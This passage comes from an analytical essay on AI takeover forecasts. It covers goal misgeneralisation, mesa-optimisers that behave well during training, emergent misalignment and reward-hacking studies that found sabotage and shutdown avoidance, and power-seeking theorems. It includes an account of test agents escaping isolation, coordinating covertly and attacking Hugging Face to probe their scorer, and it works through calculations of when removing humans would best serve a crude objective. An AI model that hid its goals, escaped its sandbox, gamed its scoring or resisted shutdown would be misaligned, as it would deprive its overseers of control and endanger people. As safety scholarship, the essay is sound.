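Langosco and colleagues then tested what the agent was pursuing by letting it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The part that chose actions had learned to go right, while the part that estimated reward had learned to value being near the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin. Anyone who examined only the reward estimates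 would have predicted the agent's behaviour wrongly.

In another of their games, agents collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. In the test levels the ratio was reversed. The agents still went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes they even tried to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what they already held. They had come to pursue keys for their own sake, although keys had only ever been useful for opening chests.

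To separate a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ:

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The left side is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal, and the right side is its probability if the agent is following a rule with no goal. Misgeneralisation requires the left side to be larger while the reward is low. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, and about 7% for an agent that got stuck. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments, so nobody can run it on a language-model agent working on the internet.

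More varied training largely fixed the problem in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent improved greatly when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins in any position. But the designers already knew they had to separate the coin from the end of the level. Suppose a system is trained on simulated crises and rewarded for avoiding nuclear detonations, and in every simulation that ended peacefully, the leaders had sent few messages in the final hours. The system might learn to limit leaders' messages, and in a real crisis it might cut off leaders who were trying to negotiate. Its designers would have to notice the coincidence before they could vary the training to correct it.

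*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, describes a more worrying version. Training might produce a network that searches internally for actions that serve some objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one its developers used to train it. If it understood that it was in training, it might temporarily behave well so that training would not change its objective. Langosco and colleagues stress that their experiments do not show mesa-optimisation. An agent can move to the right in every level without searching for anything, and a mesa-optimiser could also have the intended objective.

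Learned proxies make it hard to predict what a climate or defence system would pursue, but they don't make the particular goal in the forecast likely. The proxies in these experiments were simple features of the training environment, such as a direction, a corner or a key. A system that misgeneralised from climate training would be more likely to have a goal tied to some regularity in its simulator than one tied to the amount of carbon dioxide in the real atmosphere.

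### A goal in plain words

In the Hear This Idea interview, a host asked why people couldn't just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replied that the program has actions and observations, and that he knew of no clear way to turn a sentence into a procedure that chooses actions according to what the sentence means. This is still true of a learner like AlphaZero, because it can't take a sentence as input.

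Specifying the goal is much less of an obstacle for a language model. Pretraining connects the phrase "nuclear war" with a great deal of text about missiles, treaties and leaders, and later training makes the model act on requests. Someone can therefore type a request for an agent to reduce nuclear risk, without needing a formula for that risk or a simulator to train the agent in. This is by far the easiest way to give a 2026 system the forecast's goal.

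An instruction is only text in the model's input, so it has no effect once the software drops it, and a later message can replace it. The forecast requires a goal that people can't correct, but they can correct a goal given this way by sending a new instruction. Somebody could remove this protection by running an agent unattended and feeding it the same instruction at every step. How a model carries out an instruction also depends on the tendencies it acquired in training, which can include refusing harmful requests and cheating on tests.

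### Can a very intelligent system keep a crude goal?

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. A system clever enough to overpower humanity could therefore devote itself to a number like 280, though many people find this hard to believe. If a planner scores outcomes by −|C − 280|, changing the 280 to 400 will change the concentration it pursues but not how well it plans. The thesis concerns only what is possible, not which goals people will build into their machines or how often.

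In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the usual argument for catastrophe relies on two meanings of intelligence. The first is instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given end, which they accept could serve almost any goal. The second is the general intelligence in which the machine is supposed to surpass people. In people, this includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. We can't assume that a machine with this ability would keep a crude goal. If it lacks the ability, we need some other reason to believe that it would outdo us at everything.

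They are right that the argument often slides from one meaning to the other. But a system that can question its goal might still keep it, because it would have to judge the goal by some standard, and that standard would also come from its training. People can follow a moral argument and remain unmoved by it. A machine might also be extremely dangerous with instrumental intelligence alone, since planning, engineering and persuasion are all ways of finding means to an end. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that a crude goal would survive, but it does not rule out that possibility.

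The thesis is also less informative about language models than it looks, because their abilities and tendencies come largely from the same text. Developers shape a model's motives by adjusting the same network that holds its knowledge and manners, and changing one of these can have surprising effects on another.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others offered dangerous advice.

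The controls suggest that the deception caused the change. A model trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did one trained on the same faulty code in conversations where the user said it was for teaching a security class. Another model, trained to write faulty code only when a particular phrase appeared, gave misaligned answers mainly when that phrase was present, so a developer who tested it without the phrase would have seen little wrong.

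The journal version, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases for some models. Other groups have reproduced the effect with different training data. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, including a model with only half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers traced part of the effect to an internal feature associated with morally questionable characters, and found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it.

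Betley and colleagues wrote their bad examples on purpose, whereas Anthropic researchers studied cheating that arose during reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in real coding environments they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to the cheating. When the researchers asked it to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

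Standard safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation but left much of the misconduct in agent tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. It cheated just as much, but its wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. As with the class on security, the effect seems to depend on what the behaviour implies about the character of whoever does it.

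Despite the word "natural" in the study's title, the researchers had chosen environments where a model could cheat and told it how. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), an earlier study by a different group, trained models on examples of mostly harmless cheating, such as writing a poem to score well under a crude rule. GPT-4.1 then misbehaved in some unrelated ways, including trying to avoid being shut down, but the effects were weaker in smaller models. The link between cheating and wider misconduct therefore appears under more than one study design, though its strength varies a good deal.

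These results matter for the forecast because they show that training a language model on one narrow task can change all of its behaviour, whereas AlphaZero had no behaviour outside chess to change. But a model that says humans should be enslaved in one answer out of five is not necessarily pursuing a goal. Its remarks are more like a villain's lines from its training text than a plan it follows in every situation. Sabotage in 12% of trials is more serious because it involves action, but it also falls well short of a steady goal.

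### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is the clearest case so far of AI agents doing real damage outside a test. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many agents that it believed were isolated from the internet and from each other. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, which investigated afterwards, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

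Hundreds of agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They did not demand anything from Hugging Face, and METR's account gives no sign of a political aim or of hostility to people.

METR had to infer the agents' motive partly from their messages and written reasoning, which may not fully reveal what caused their behaviour. Even so, the attack fits neither side of the dispute about reward perfectly. The agents were pursuing something closely connected to their score, as Cohen would expect, and went well outside the task to do it. But they were trying to learn how the scoring worked, and training on gameable tests could also have strengthened a habit of investigating scorers.

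### From a score to the state of the world

For an agent that pursues a score, what happens after the test ends usually makes no difference. Reinforcement learning maximises the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which every term after the end of the test is zero. The agent endangers the people and machines that stand between it and its score. In the Hugging Face attack, that included an outside company, but the agents would have gained nothing by attacking a coal-fired power station.

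A goal about the world has no such end. If a system must keep carbon dioxide at 280 parts per million, anyone who might burn fuel is a potential problem, now or in later generations. If it must ensure that there is never a nuclear war, every physicist and government will matter for as long as any exist. The forecast therefore depends on the system having a world-scale goal, and for the same reason, evidence of cheating on tests cannot establish the forecast's third claim.

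Cohen's argument shows how the difference could shrink. His agent's only goal is a high score, but it keeps receiving scores indefinitely, so protecting them becomes a permanent task that involves everyone on Earth. The discount factor γ strongly affects this. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% as much as an immediate one, and with γ = 0.9999 it counts for about 90% as much. The agent with the higher γ therefore has far more reason to prepare for distant threats, even though both agents have the same reward.

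Developers have commercial reasons to lengthen these horizons, because customers want agents that can manage a project for months. Silver and Sutton also want agents that learn from a single continuous stream of experience. Neither kind of agent would automatically acquire a climate goal. But an agent that worked for years towards a measured carbon dioxide level, and kept learning from the measurements, would be scored indefinitely and would have a reason to take account of anyone who could change its score.

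## Would removing humans achieve a climate or nuclear goal?

The forecast's fourth claim is that if a system acquired a lasting goal about carbon dioxide or nuclear war, removing people would score better than any other plan open to it. This is true for some versions of the goal. For others, including Russell's target of preindustrial carbon dioxide levels, removing people would leave the target unmet for more than a thousand years.

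### Four ways to reach zero emissions

Energy economists often use a formula known as the Kaya identity, after the Japanese economist Yoichi Kaya:

F = P × (G / P) × (E / G) × (F / E)

F is the carbon dioxide emitted from energy use each year, P is population, G is total income and E is energy use. The four factors are therefore population, income per person, energy per unit of income and carbon dioxide per unit of energy. Rough current values are 8 billion people, $13,000 each, 6 megajoules per dollar and 60 grams per megajoule, which multiply to about 37 billion tonnes a year. (Cleared forests and cement add more.)

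Emissions are zero if any factor in the formula is zero. The formula therefore gives the same result for a world without people as for a world of eight billion people with carbon-free energy. The choice between them depends on what else the score counts.

A system that minimised only total emissions would choose removing people over a clean-energy programme, because removing people would be faster. If a clean-energy programme cut emissions from 37 billion tonnes a year to zero in a straight line over 30 years, the world would emit 37 × 30 / 2 = 555 billion tonnes in that time. If removing everyone took one year, the total would be about 19 billion tonnes.

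Killing eight billion people would save 536 billion tonnes, or 67 tonnes per person. If the score also treated each death as equal to a certain number of tonnes, the killing would stop being worthwhile once that number exceeded 67. An average person is responsible for that much in less than 15 years, so even a very small weight on human life would reverse the ranking.

That weight would not cover the slower plan in Russell's example, in which the system persuades people to have fewer children. If the population fell to zero in a straight line over 80 years and nothing else changed, emissions would total 1,480 billion tonnes, compared with 555 billion for clean energy alone. Combining the two would lower the total to about 486 billion tonnes, so a system whose goal is the lowest possible total would have no reason to stop at clean energy.

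### Carbon dioxide after emissions stop

Russell's target is a concentration of carbon dioxide, which would stay high long after emissions reached zero. Oceans and plants have absorbed roughly half of what people have emitted. They would absorb some of the rest, but the ocean's capacity is limited, and about a fifth of all emissions would probably still be in the air after a thousand years. The air now holds a little under 430 parts per million, about 150 above the preindustrial level. If that excess shrank from half of emissions to a fifth, it would fall to about 60 parts per million, so a world without people would still be at around 340 in the year 3000.

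Getting to 280 parts per million sooner would mean taking carbon dioxide out of the air. The present excess is about 1,170 billion tonnes, at almost 8 billion tonnes per part per million, and even more would have to be removed because the oceans and land would release some of what they had absorbed. If capturing a tonne took 8 gigajoules, which is within the range for current machines, removing the excess alone would take about 15 years of the world's total energy use. Somebody would also have to mine the materials and build and repair the machines.

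A system that removed people before it had robots to do all this work would ruin its own plan. Once it had the robots, people who still burned fossil fuels would make its task harder by emitting 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. But a system with that much industry could also supply them with clean energy.

The discount factor γ, which sets how much later results count, can reverse the choice. As an invented example, suppose that removing people leaves the concentration an average of 120 parts per million above the target forever. Keeping them leaves it 150 above for 50 years, while they and the system build a removal industry, and exactly on target afterwards. The discounted totals, with each year's gap multiplied by γ once more than the last, are

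remove people: 120 / (1 − γ)

keep people: 150 × (1 − γ⁵⁰) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.95 per year, the numerator of the second fraction is about 138, so removing people gives the smaller total. With γ = 0.99, it is about 59 and keeping them is much better, so in this case the system that gives less weight to the future is the dangerous one.

### The only certain way to prevent nuclear war

If the chance of a nuclear war is p each year, the chance of at least one in T years is

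1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

| Yearly risk | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Nobody knows the true yearly risk, so these values only illustrate the calculation. At any constant yearly risk above zero, nuclear war becomes nearly certain over a long enough period. Eliminating the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would bring the risk to zero for a time, but people would still know how to build them, so over an unlimited period only a world without people rules out nuclear war completely.

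The yearly risk of nuclear war doesn't have to stay constant, however. If it started at 1% and fell by a twentieth each year, the chance of a war ever happening would be about 18%. A system told to make the chance of war as low as possible has a reason to keep reducing the risk, even by removing humans, but a more modest goal would remove most of that reason. For example, keeping the chance of war below 10% over the next century requires a yearly risk of about 0.1%, which treaties and better warning systems might achieve.

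A system with this goal couldn't remove people with nuclear weapons, since that would be the very event it was supposed to prevent. Other methods would take time, and governments that noticed might fire their missiles at whoever they blamed. Let q be the chance that an attempt to remove people sets off a nuclear war. The attempt makes sense only if q is smaller than the risk of leaving people alone, which, with discounting, is

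p / (1 − γ(1 − p))

This calculation counts a war in year t as γᵗ times as bad as a war today. If the yearly chance of war is p = 0.1% and γ = 0.95, the discounted risk of war is about 2%, so the system would need to be almost certain of avoiding retaliation before removing humans. With γ = 0.999 the discounted risk is 50%, and even a plan with a 40% chance of retaliation would pass. Giving more weight to the future therefore makes this system more dangerous, although it made the system with the carbon dioxide target safer.

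### What happens to the things a score leaves out

These examples depend on numbers that could easily be different. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) looked for a general rule about objectives that leave out something people value. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot receives an objective that includes only some of these attributes and pursues it as far as possible.

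Suppose 10 units of resources are split between climate (c) and human welfare (w), and the true value to people is √c + √w, so each extra unit spent on either one adds less than the one before. An even split gives √5 + √5, or about 4.47. A robot that maximizes only c spends all 10 units on climate, which gives people √10, or about 3.16.

As long as any resources remain in w (welfare), the robot can improve its score by moving a little to c (climate), so it stops only when w is as low as it can go. This assumes that all welfare uses resources that could serve the climate instead, which may not be true of a village that runs on its own solar panels.

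Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a stronger result than this example shows, that under two conditions the robot eventually pushes the true value below any given level. The first condition is, roughly, that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or leaves the world in a bad state. This holds, for instance, if extra units of each attribute bring people less and less benefit for the resources they use. The second is that something the objective leaves out can fall low enough to outweigh all the gains. The square-root example fails the second condition because its value never drops below 3.16. If we replace √w with the natural logarithm of w, the value is about 3.85 at the even split and −1.44 when w is 0.01, and it falls without limit as w approaches zero.

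A system with an incomplete objective may benefit people at first. In one example, a recommendation system has to balance advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of its community, but its objective includes only two of these. Whichever two the designers choose, the total value to people rises for a while and then falls. A climate system could likewise begin by insulating houses and closing coal plants, which would benefit nearly everyone, and cause harm only after it had run out of improvements that required little sacrifice.

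The theorem also assumes that more of a mentioned attribute is always better. A target of 280 parts per million doesn't fit this assumption, because a system that has reached 280 gains nothing by taking more from people. It could still use resources to make sure the concentration stayed there, as in Cohen's argument about an agent that never stops protecting its reward.

### How much would a safe objective have to include?

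A designer might respond by listing everything people value. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much information such an objective would need if the system were extremely capable and judged only outcomes. Their lower bound, in bits, is

D / a

Here a is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the circumstances it might face, for whichever outcome is easiest to reach. The smaller a is, the more alternatives the objective has to rank correctly. D measures the distance between the value v that counts as safe and a value q close to what the system would produce if its objective had nothing to do with what people want:

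D = v log₂(v / q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v) / (1 − q))

With v = 0.5 and q = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is less than the text of a typical novel. The bound becomes alarming only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare, as Marklund and colleagues expect. They suggest that describing one outcome in full might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But their proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others, except within groups of outcomes with exactly the same value. People generalise much more freely. For example, someone who knows that killing everyone in France is bad can infer that killing everyone in Spain is bad too.

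In their electricity grid example, a utility company gives a coding agent an objective based on the number of power cuts and on passing regular simulation tests. Most of the cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The danger comes from the agent's competence, because an agent that acted at random would probably never get its code accepted.

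None of this is specific to extinction. Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen level, so a blackout or a dictatorship could count. They also point out that many current systems train for a limited time and then run with fixed parameters, so these systems do not explicitly maximise any objective while in use.

### People as obstacles and rivals

People could also get in the way of a goal that their absence alone would not achieve. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged, improve their own abilities and acquire resources. These are instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve other goals. Bostrom later developed the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis.

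A system given the carbon dioxide target might have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because if it expects to do more for the target than people would without it, being switched off would mean a higher concentration. It would also need an enormous amount of energy to remove carbon dioxide, and people use energy for other things. Goals unrelated to climate can give a system a reason to seek resources too. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites a suggestion by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a machine asked to prove a famous mathematical conjecture might turn the whole planet into computers.

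There is now some evidence of such behaviour in real agents. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026 that the agents had worked hard to get better internet access. They described it as a general capability that might help the group, and had no particular use planned for it. This fits Omohundro's prediction well, though better internet access is far less than control over people.

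### Can mathematics show that machines will seek power?

Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the argument. Suppose a machine can end up in one of three states (off, room A or room B), and the rewards for them are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Being off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders. With 99 rooms, it would have the highest reward in only 1% of orders. Most ways of assigning the rewards therefore favour staying on, because a machine that is on can reach more states.

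They define the power of a state s as

power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state has a power of 2/3 if the agent can either stay there or move permanently to one other state, because 2/3 is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

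They proved that if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, the first action is better at least as often as the second when rewards are shuffled among the states. It follows that most shufflings favour avoiding shutdown for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the guaranteed share of shufflings that favour the action with more options from a half to three-quarters in a small example. It also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying at once the best choice for the player in the video game Pac-Man.

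The theorems assume that the world is finite, that the agent sees all of it, and that the agent always finds the best policy. No real system meets these conditions, though a chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. The theorems also depend on how far ahead the agent looks, because an agent that cares only about the next state gains nothing from having many options afterwards. Turner and colleagues conjecture that farsighted agents would gather resources at others' expense, but say they don't yet understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone else.

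The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the theorems fall well short of showing that AI would cause human extinction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

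He also objects to counting states. Suppose we replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either agents really would go, which gives engineers an easy way to make them harmless, or a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. We also can't infer which rewards developers will produce from the share of shuffled rewards that favour power. Turner and colleagues concede part of this, since designers usually try to choose a good reward.

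The bank example is less reassuring about the system in the forecast, which is assumed to have one goal and no moral constraints. We also don't need to count reward functions for that system, because we know its goal and can ask whether shutdown or human interference would hinder that goal. Thorstad's point is then a reason to doubt the third claim instead, that developers would build a system with a single unconstrained goal.

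Thorstad reports another objection, from fellow philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering people might reduce a machine's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. The theorems offer some support for this. Turner and colleagues note that a robot moving through a room with a vase will tend not to break it straight away, because a broken vase rules out every future that includes an intact one. Killing everyone is also irreversible, so the theorems, taken at face value, give a machine more reason to control people than to exterminate them, at least until it is sure that it will never need them. A machine that could easily recreate people, or whose goal made them worthless in every future, would lose little by removing them.

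*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds an important kernel of truth in instrumental convergence, and argues that results about it are more likely to predict behaviour if future agents have a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power. Unlike a system with a modest chance of gaining a little more power, a system that could take everything does not have to account for how people would respond.

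### Rules, limits and penalties

Marklund and colleagues argue that designers can't forbid every bad plan because there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics is a broader rule that forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm through inaction. Wells points out that climate change harms people, and so does eliminating them to stop it. A robot under this law would still need some way to compare the harms.

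Designers can instead make the task smaller. A system asked to design a battery, or to halve one city's emissions within five years, gains much less from controlling the world than one that must hold atmospheric carbon dioxide at 280 parts per million forever. But people want large results, and might link thousands of small tasks into a chain with an open-ended purpose.

They can also limit how hard the system pursues its score. Marklund and colleagues analyse a method that resembles a common practice in training language models:

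maximise λ × score − KL(P ‖ P₀)

P₀ is a harmless starting pattern of behaviour, P is the new one, and KL measures how far P has moved from P₀. A small λ keeps the system close to where it started. There is a proof that optimizing even an objective with very little information about what people want can improve on the starting point, provided λ is low enough. But the proof doesn't specify how low, and a company that sees its competitors' systems achieve more will be tempted to raise λ.

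A penalty for side effects more directly addresses what the objective omits. In the earlier example, suppose the world begins with 1 unit for the climate, 5 for welfare and 4 unused, for a value of about 3.24. If the robot must leave welfare at 5, the best it can do is put the 4 unused units into the climate, which raises the value to 4.47. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works in general in their model, but the robot must be able to hold constant many things nobody has told it about.

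Some proposals therefore penalise any large departure from what would have happened without the machine. This is a poor fit for the goals in the forecast, because replacing the world's energy supply would be a very large change, and so would preventing a nuclear war that would otherwise have happened. A penalty strong enough to rule out catastrophe could also stop the machine from achieving these goals.

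People could also keep revising the objective. In the example, with 2 units for the climate and 8 for welfare, another unit for the climate is worth about twice as much to people as another for welfare. They can safely tell the robot to increase c and to stop when the two are equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates keep improving the outcome if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates and never wastes what it takes from w. If it might destroy a great deal of welfare for a tiny gain in c, people get the best guarantee by switching it off immediately. The method also fails if the robot stops people from changing the objective, which a robot with a fixed goal may have a reason to do.

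### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's remedy is meant to take away that reason. The machine's job is to satisfy people's preferences, but it doesn't know what they are and has to learn about them from what people say and do. In the off-switch game, which Russell and three colleagues published in 2017, the machine is considering a plan whose value to people, U, is uncertain. It can go ahead, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or let a person decide. A person who always judges correctly allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so letting them decide is worth

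E[max(U, 0)]

Letting a person decide is never worth less on average than going ahead (E[U]) or switching off (0), so the machine loses nothing by leaving the off switch with the person. Suppose a climate plan has a 95% chance of being worth 10 and a 5% chance of being worth −100. Going ahead is worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 on average. Letting the person decide is worth 9.5, because the person would stop the plan if it were bad. A machine that was certain its plan was good would gain nothing by asking.

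The advantage of asking shrinks if people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly 40% of the time, asking is worth only 3.7, and the machine does better by going ahead. Going ahead can also be better when the person is much more reliable, once the machine has learned a lot. If it estimates the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, going ahead is worth 9.89, but asking a person who is wrong 5% of the time is worth about 9.49. That would be fine if the machine's confidence were justified. If it were wrong about what people want, they would lose the off switch just when they needed it.

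Russell acknowledges other difficulties. People often act against their own preferences, so a machine that took every action at face value would conclude that a chess player who made a losing move wanted to lose. People also disagree with each other, which matters a great deal for questions such as how much today's drivers should give up for people alive in 2100.

A machine might gradually change people's preferences so that they become easier to satisfy. One case is Russell's example of a system that persuades people to have fewer children. If the persuasion worked, people would sincerely want small families and would not object even if the machine consulted them at every step. Its designers would have to decide whether to count the preferences people had before the machine influenced them or the ones they have afterwards, which Russell lists as an open problem.

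## Would a system that understands people take the goal literally?

A machine that could defeat humanity would have to know a great deal about people, yet Russell's climate system seems to miss the obvious fact that people who want less carbon dioxide in the air also want to stay alive. The psychologist Steven Pinker raises this objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He finds it absurd to imagine a machine clever enough to rewire human brains but unable to understand a request. In his view, intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and balancing one aim against another, so a machine without these abilities would be too stupid to be dangerous.

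Bostrom's answer, as in his example of the smiles, is that the machine may know what its makers meant and still pursue the goal it has. One can write its decision as

choose the plan a with the highest E[S(outcome) | a, K]

Knowing what people meant helps the machine predict what each plan will lead to, including when its makers will become suspicious, but it does not change how the machine scores those plans. Bostrom suggests that the machine might even use this knowledge to seem cooperative until nobody could stop it. Tax lawyers do something milder when they know exactly what a parliament intended and use that knowledge to find loopholes.

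This reply works best for a machine whose score and knowledge are separate parts. It is weaker for a system that receives its goal as a sentence, because the system has to interpret the sentence before it has a goal. In the design that Russell recommends, a command is only evidence about what people want. Suppose that one client in a million would accept human extinction to get carbon dioxide to 280 parts per million. All million would type the same request, so the request doesn't raise the chance that a particular client would accept extinction. A machine that reasoned this way, and wanted to satisfy its client, would rule out extinction without being told to. Pinker is right that understanding would be enough for such a machine, but Bostrom's point is that people still have to build one that wants to satisfy its client.

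### LeCun's brakes

Yann LeCun is often named alongside Pinker, but his main argument is about the designers. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator", which led to a long public debate with Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the debate.

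In a simple model from Russell, a robot earns a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and nothing for anything else. A person may switch it off on the way, with probability ε, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Its expected reward is 1 − ε if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore better however small ε is, even if the robot has no hatred or survival instinct.

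LeCun did not dispute the calculation. He thought only a fantasy world would contain people who were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and foolish enough to give it that objective. With a penalty h for disabling someone, the robot presses the button only if

1 − h > 1 − ε, that is, if h < ε

If the chance of being switched off is 1%, any penalty above 0.01 protects the person. LeCun compared leaving out such terms to building a car without brakes, and asked "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He added that designers could insert new terms whenever something unforeseen went wrong, much as societies use education and law to correct people. Zador argued that killing people is risky for a robot that isn't all-powerful, because they may retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could simply put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he also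 wants to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

The penalty works in the coffee example because the model contains only one way to do harm. Richard Mallah, who also took part, said that there are too many caveats to add each of them to an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell a system before they have got it right. Russell's evidence was Facebook, which LeCun had said no longer maximised clicks. Russell took this to mean that a powerful system had already run with the wrong objective, while LeCun thought it showed the correction working as it should. Russell also pointed to the fossil fuel companies, which are made up of people who understand that others want a stable climate. He said that people created the corporation to pursue profit, with no intention of endangering anyone, and that the oil companies began planning for global warming five decades ago and outmanoeuvred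 everyone else.

Bengio thought the disagreement was partly about how much risk to accept. He suggested that a 99.9% chance of fixing the objective might satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell. The risk of at least one failure grows with the number of attempts. If a thousand developers each built a system with a 99.9% chance of success, and their failures were independent, the chance that all of them succeeded would be about 37%. Bengio also worried that one careless or greedy person might release a dangerous system whatever everyone else did.

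Turner's *review of debate on instrumental convergence* finds good points on both sides but also finds that "confusion hangs thick in the air". One source of the confusion is that Russell was describing what follows from a fixed objective, while LeCun was predicting what engineers would do, so both can be right. LeCun also said in 2019 that almost no AI system was autonomous, because systems were trained in advance and then ran without regard to their objective. Language-model agents have weakened that defence. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests, though its developers presumably knew about safeguards.

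### What language models changed

The older worry was about timing. Nobody knew how to write human values as a formula. A superintelligent machine could presumably work them out, but by then it might already have the wrong goal and resist attempts to change it.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should have changed some minds about this. He observed that the model could judge everyday moral questions about as well as an ordinary person, and that anyone could ask it. People therefore had something close to a usable description of human values well before any machine could overpower them. Barnett was responding to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose researchers have long warned that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. He claimed that specifying human values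 had turned out to be easier than they had expected, but stressed that he was not accusing them of having thought AI would fail to understand those values.

MIRI's researchers replied that they had never regarded understanding as the main difficulty. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had titled a 2013 essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". A model that can predict which answers people would approve of contains information about their values, but those values may not determine how it acts. Barnett accepts this distinction, so the remaining dispute is over how much of the original problem his argument removes.

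Language models have removed much of the difficulty of ruling out a literal reading of the climate goal. A developer can now ask one whether people would approve of a plan that cuts emissions by killing them, and will get the answer no. The developer can use that answer to block the plan or to train another system. Neither was possible with a score like −|C − 280|, where C is the carbon dioxide concentration in parts per million.

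The remaining difficulty is that a judge which does well on ordinary cases may do badly when a powerful system searches for whatever pleases it most. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model, a network that scores answers, to stand in for true human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then selected answers that the imitations scored highly. The imitation's score kept rising. The true score rose at first and then fell. When they chose the best of many answers, the true score roughly followed

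R(d) = d(α − βd)

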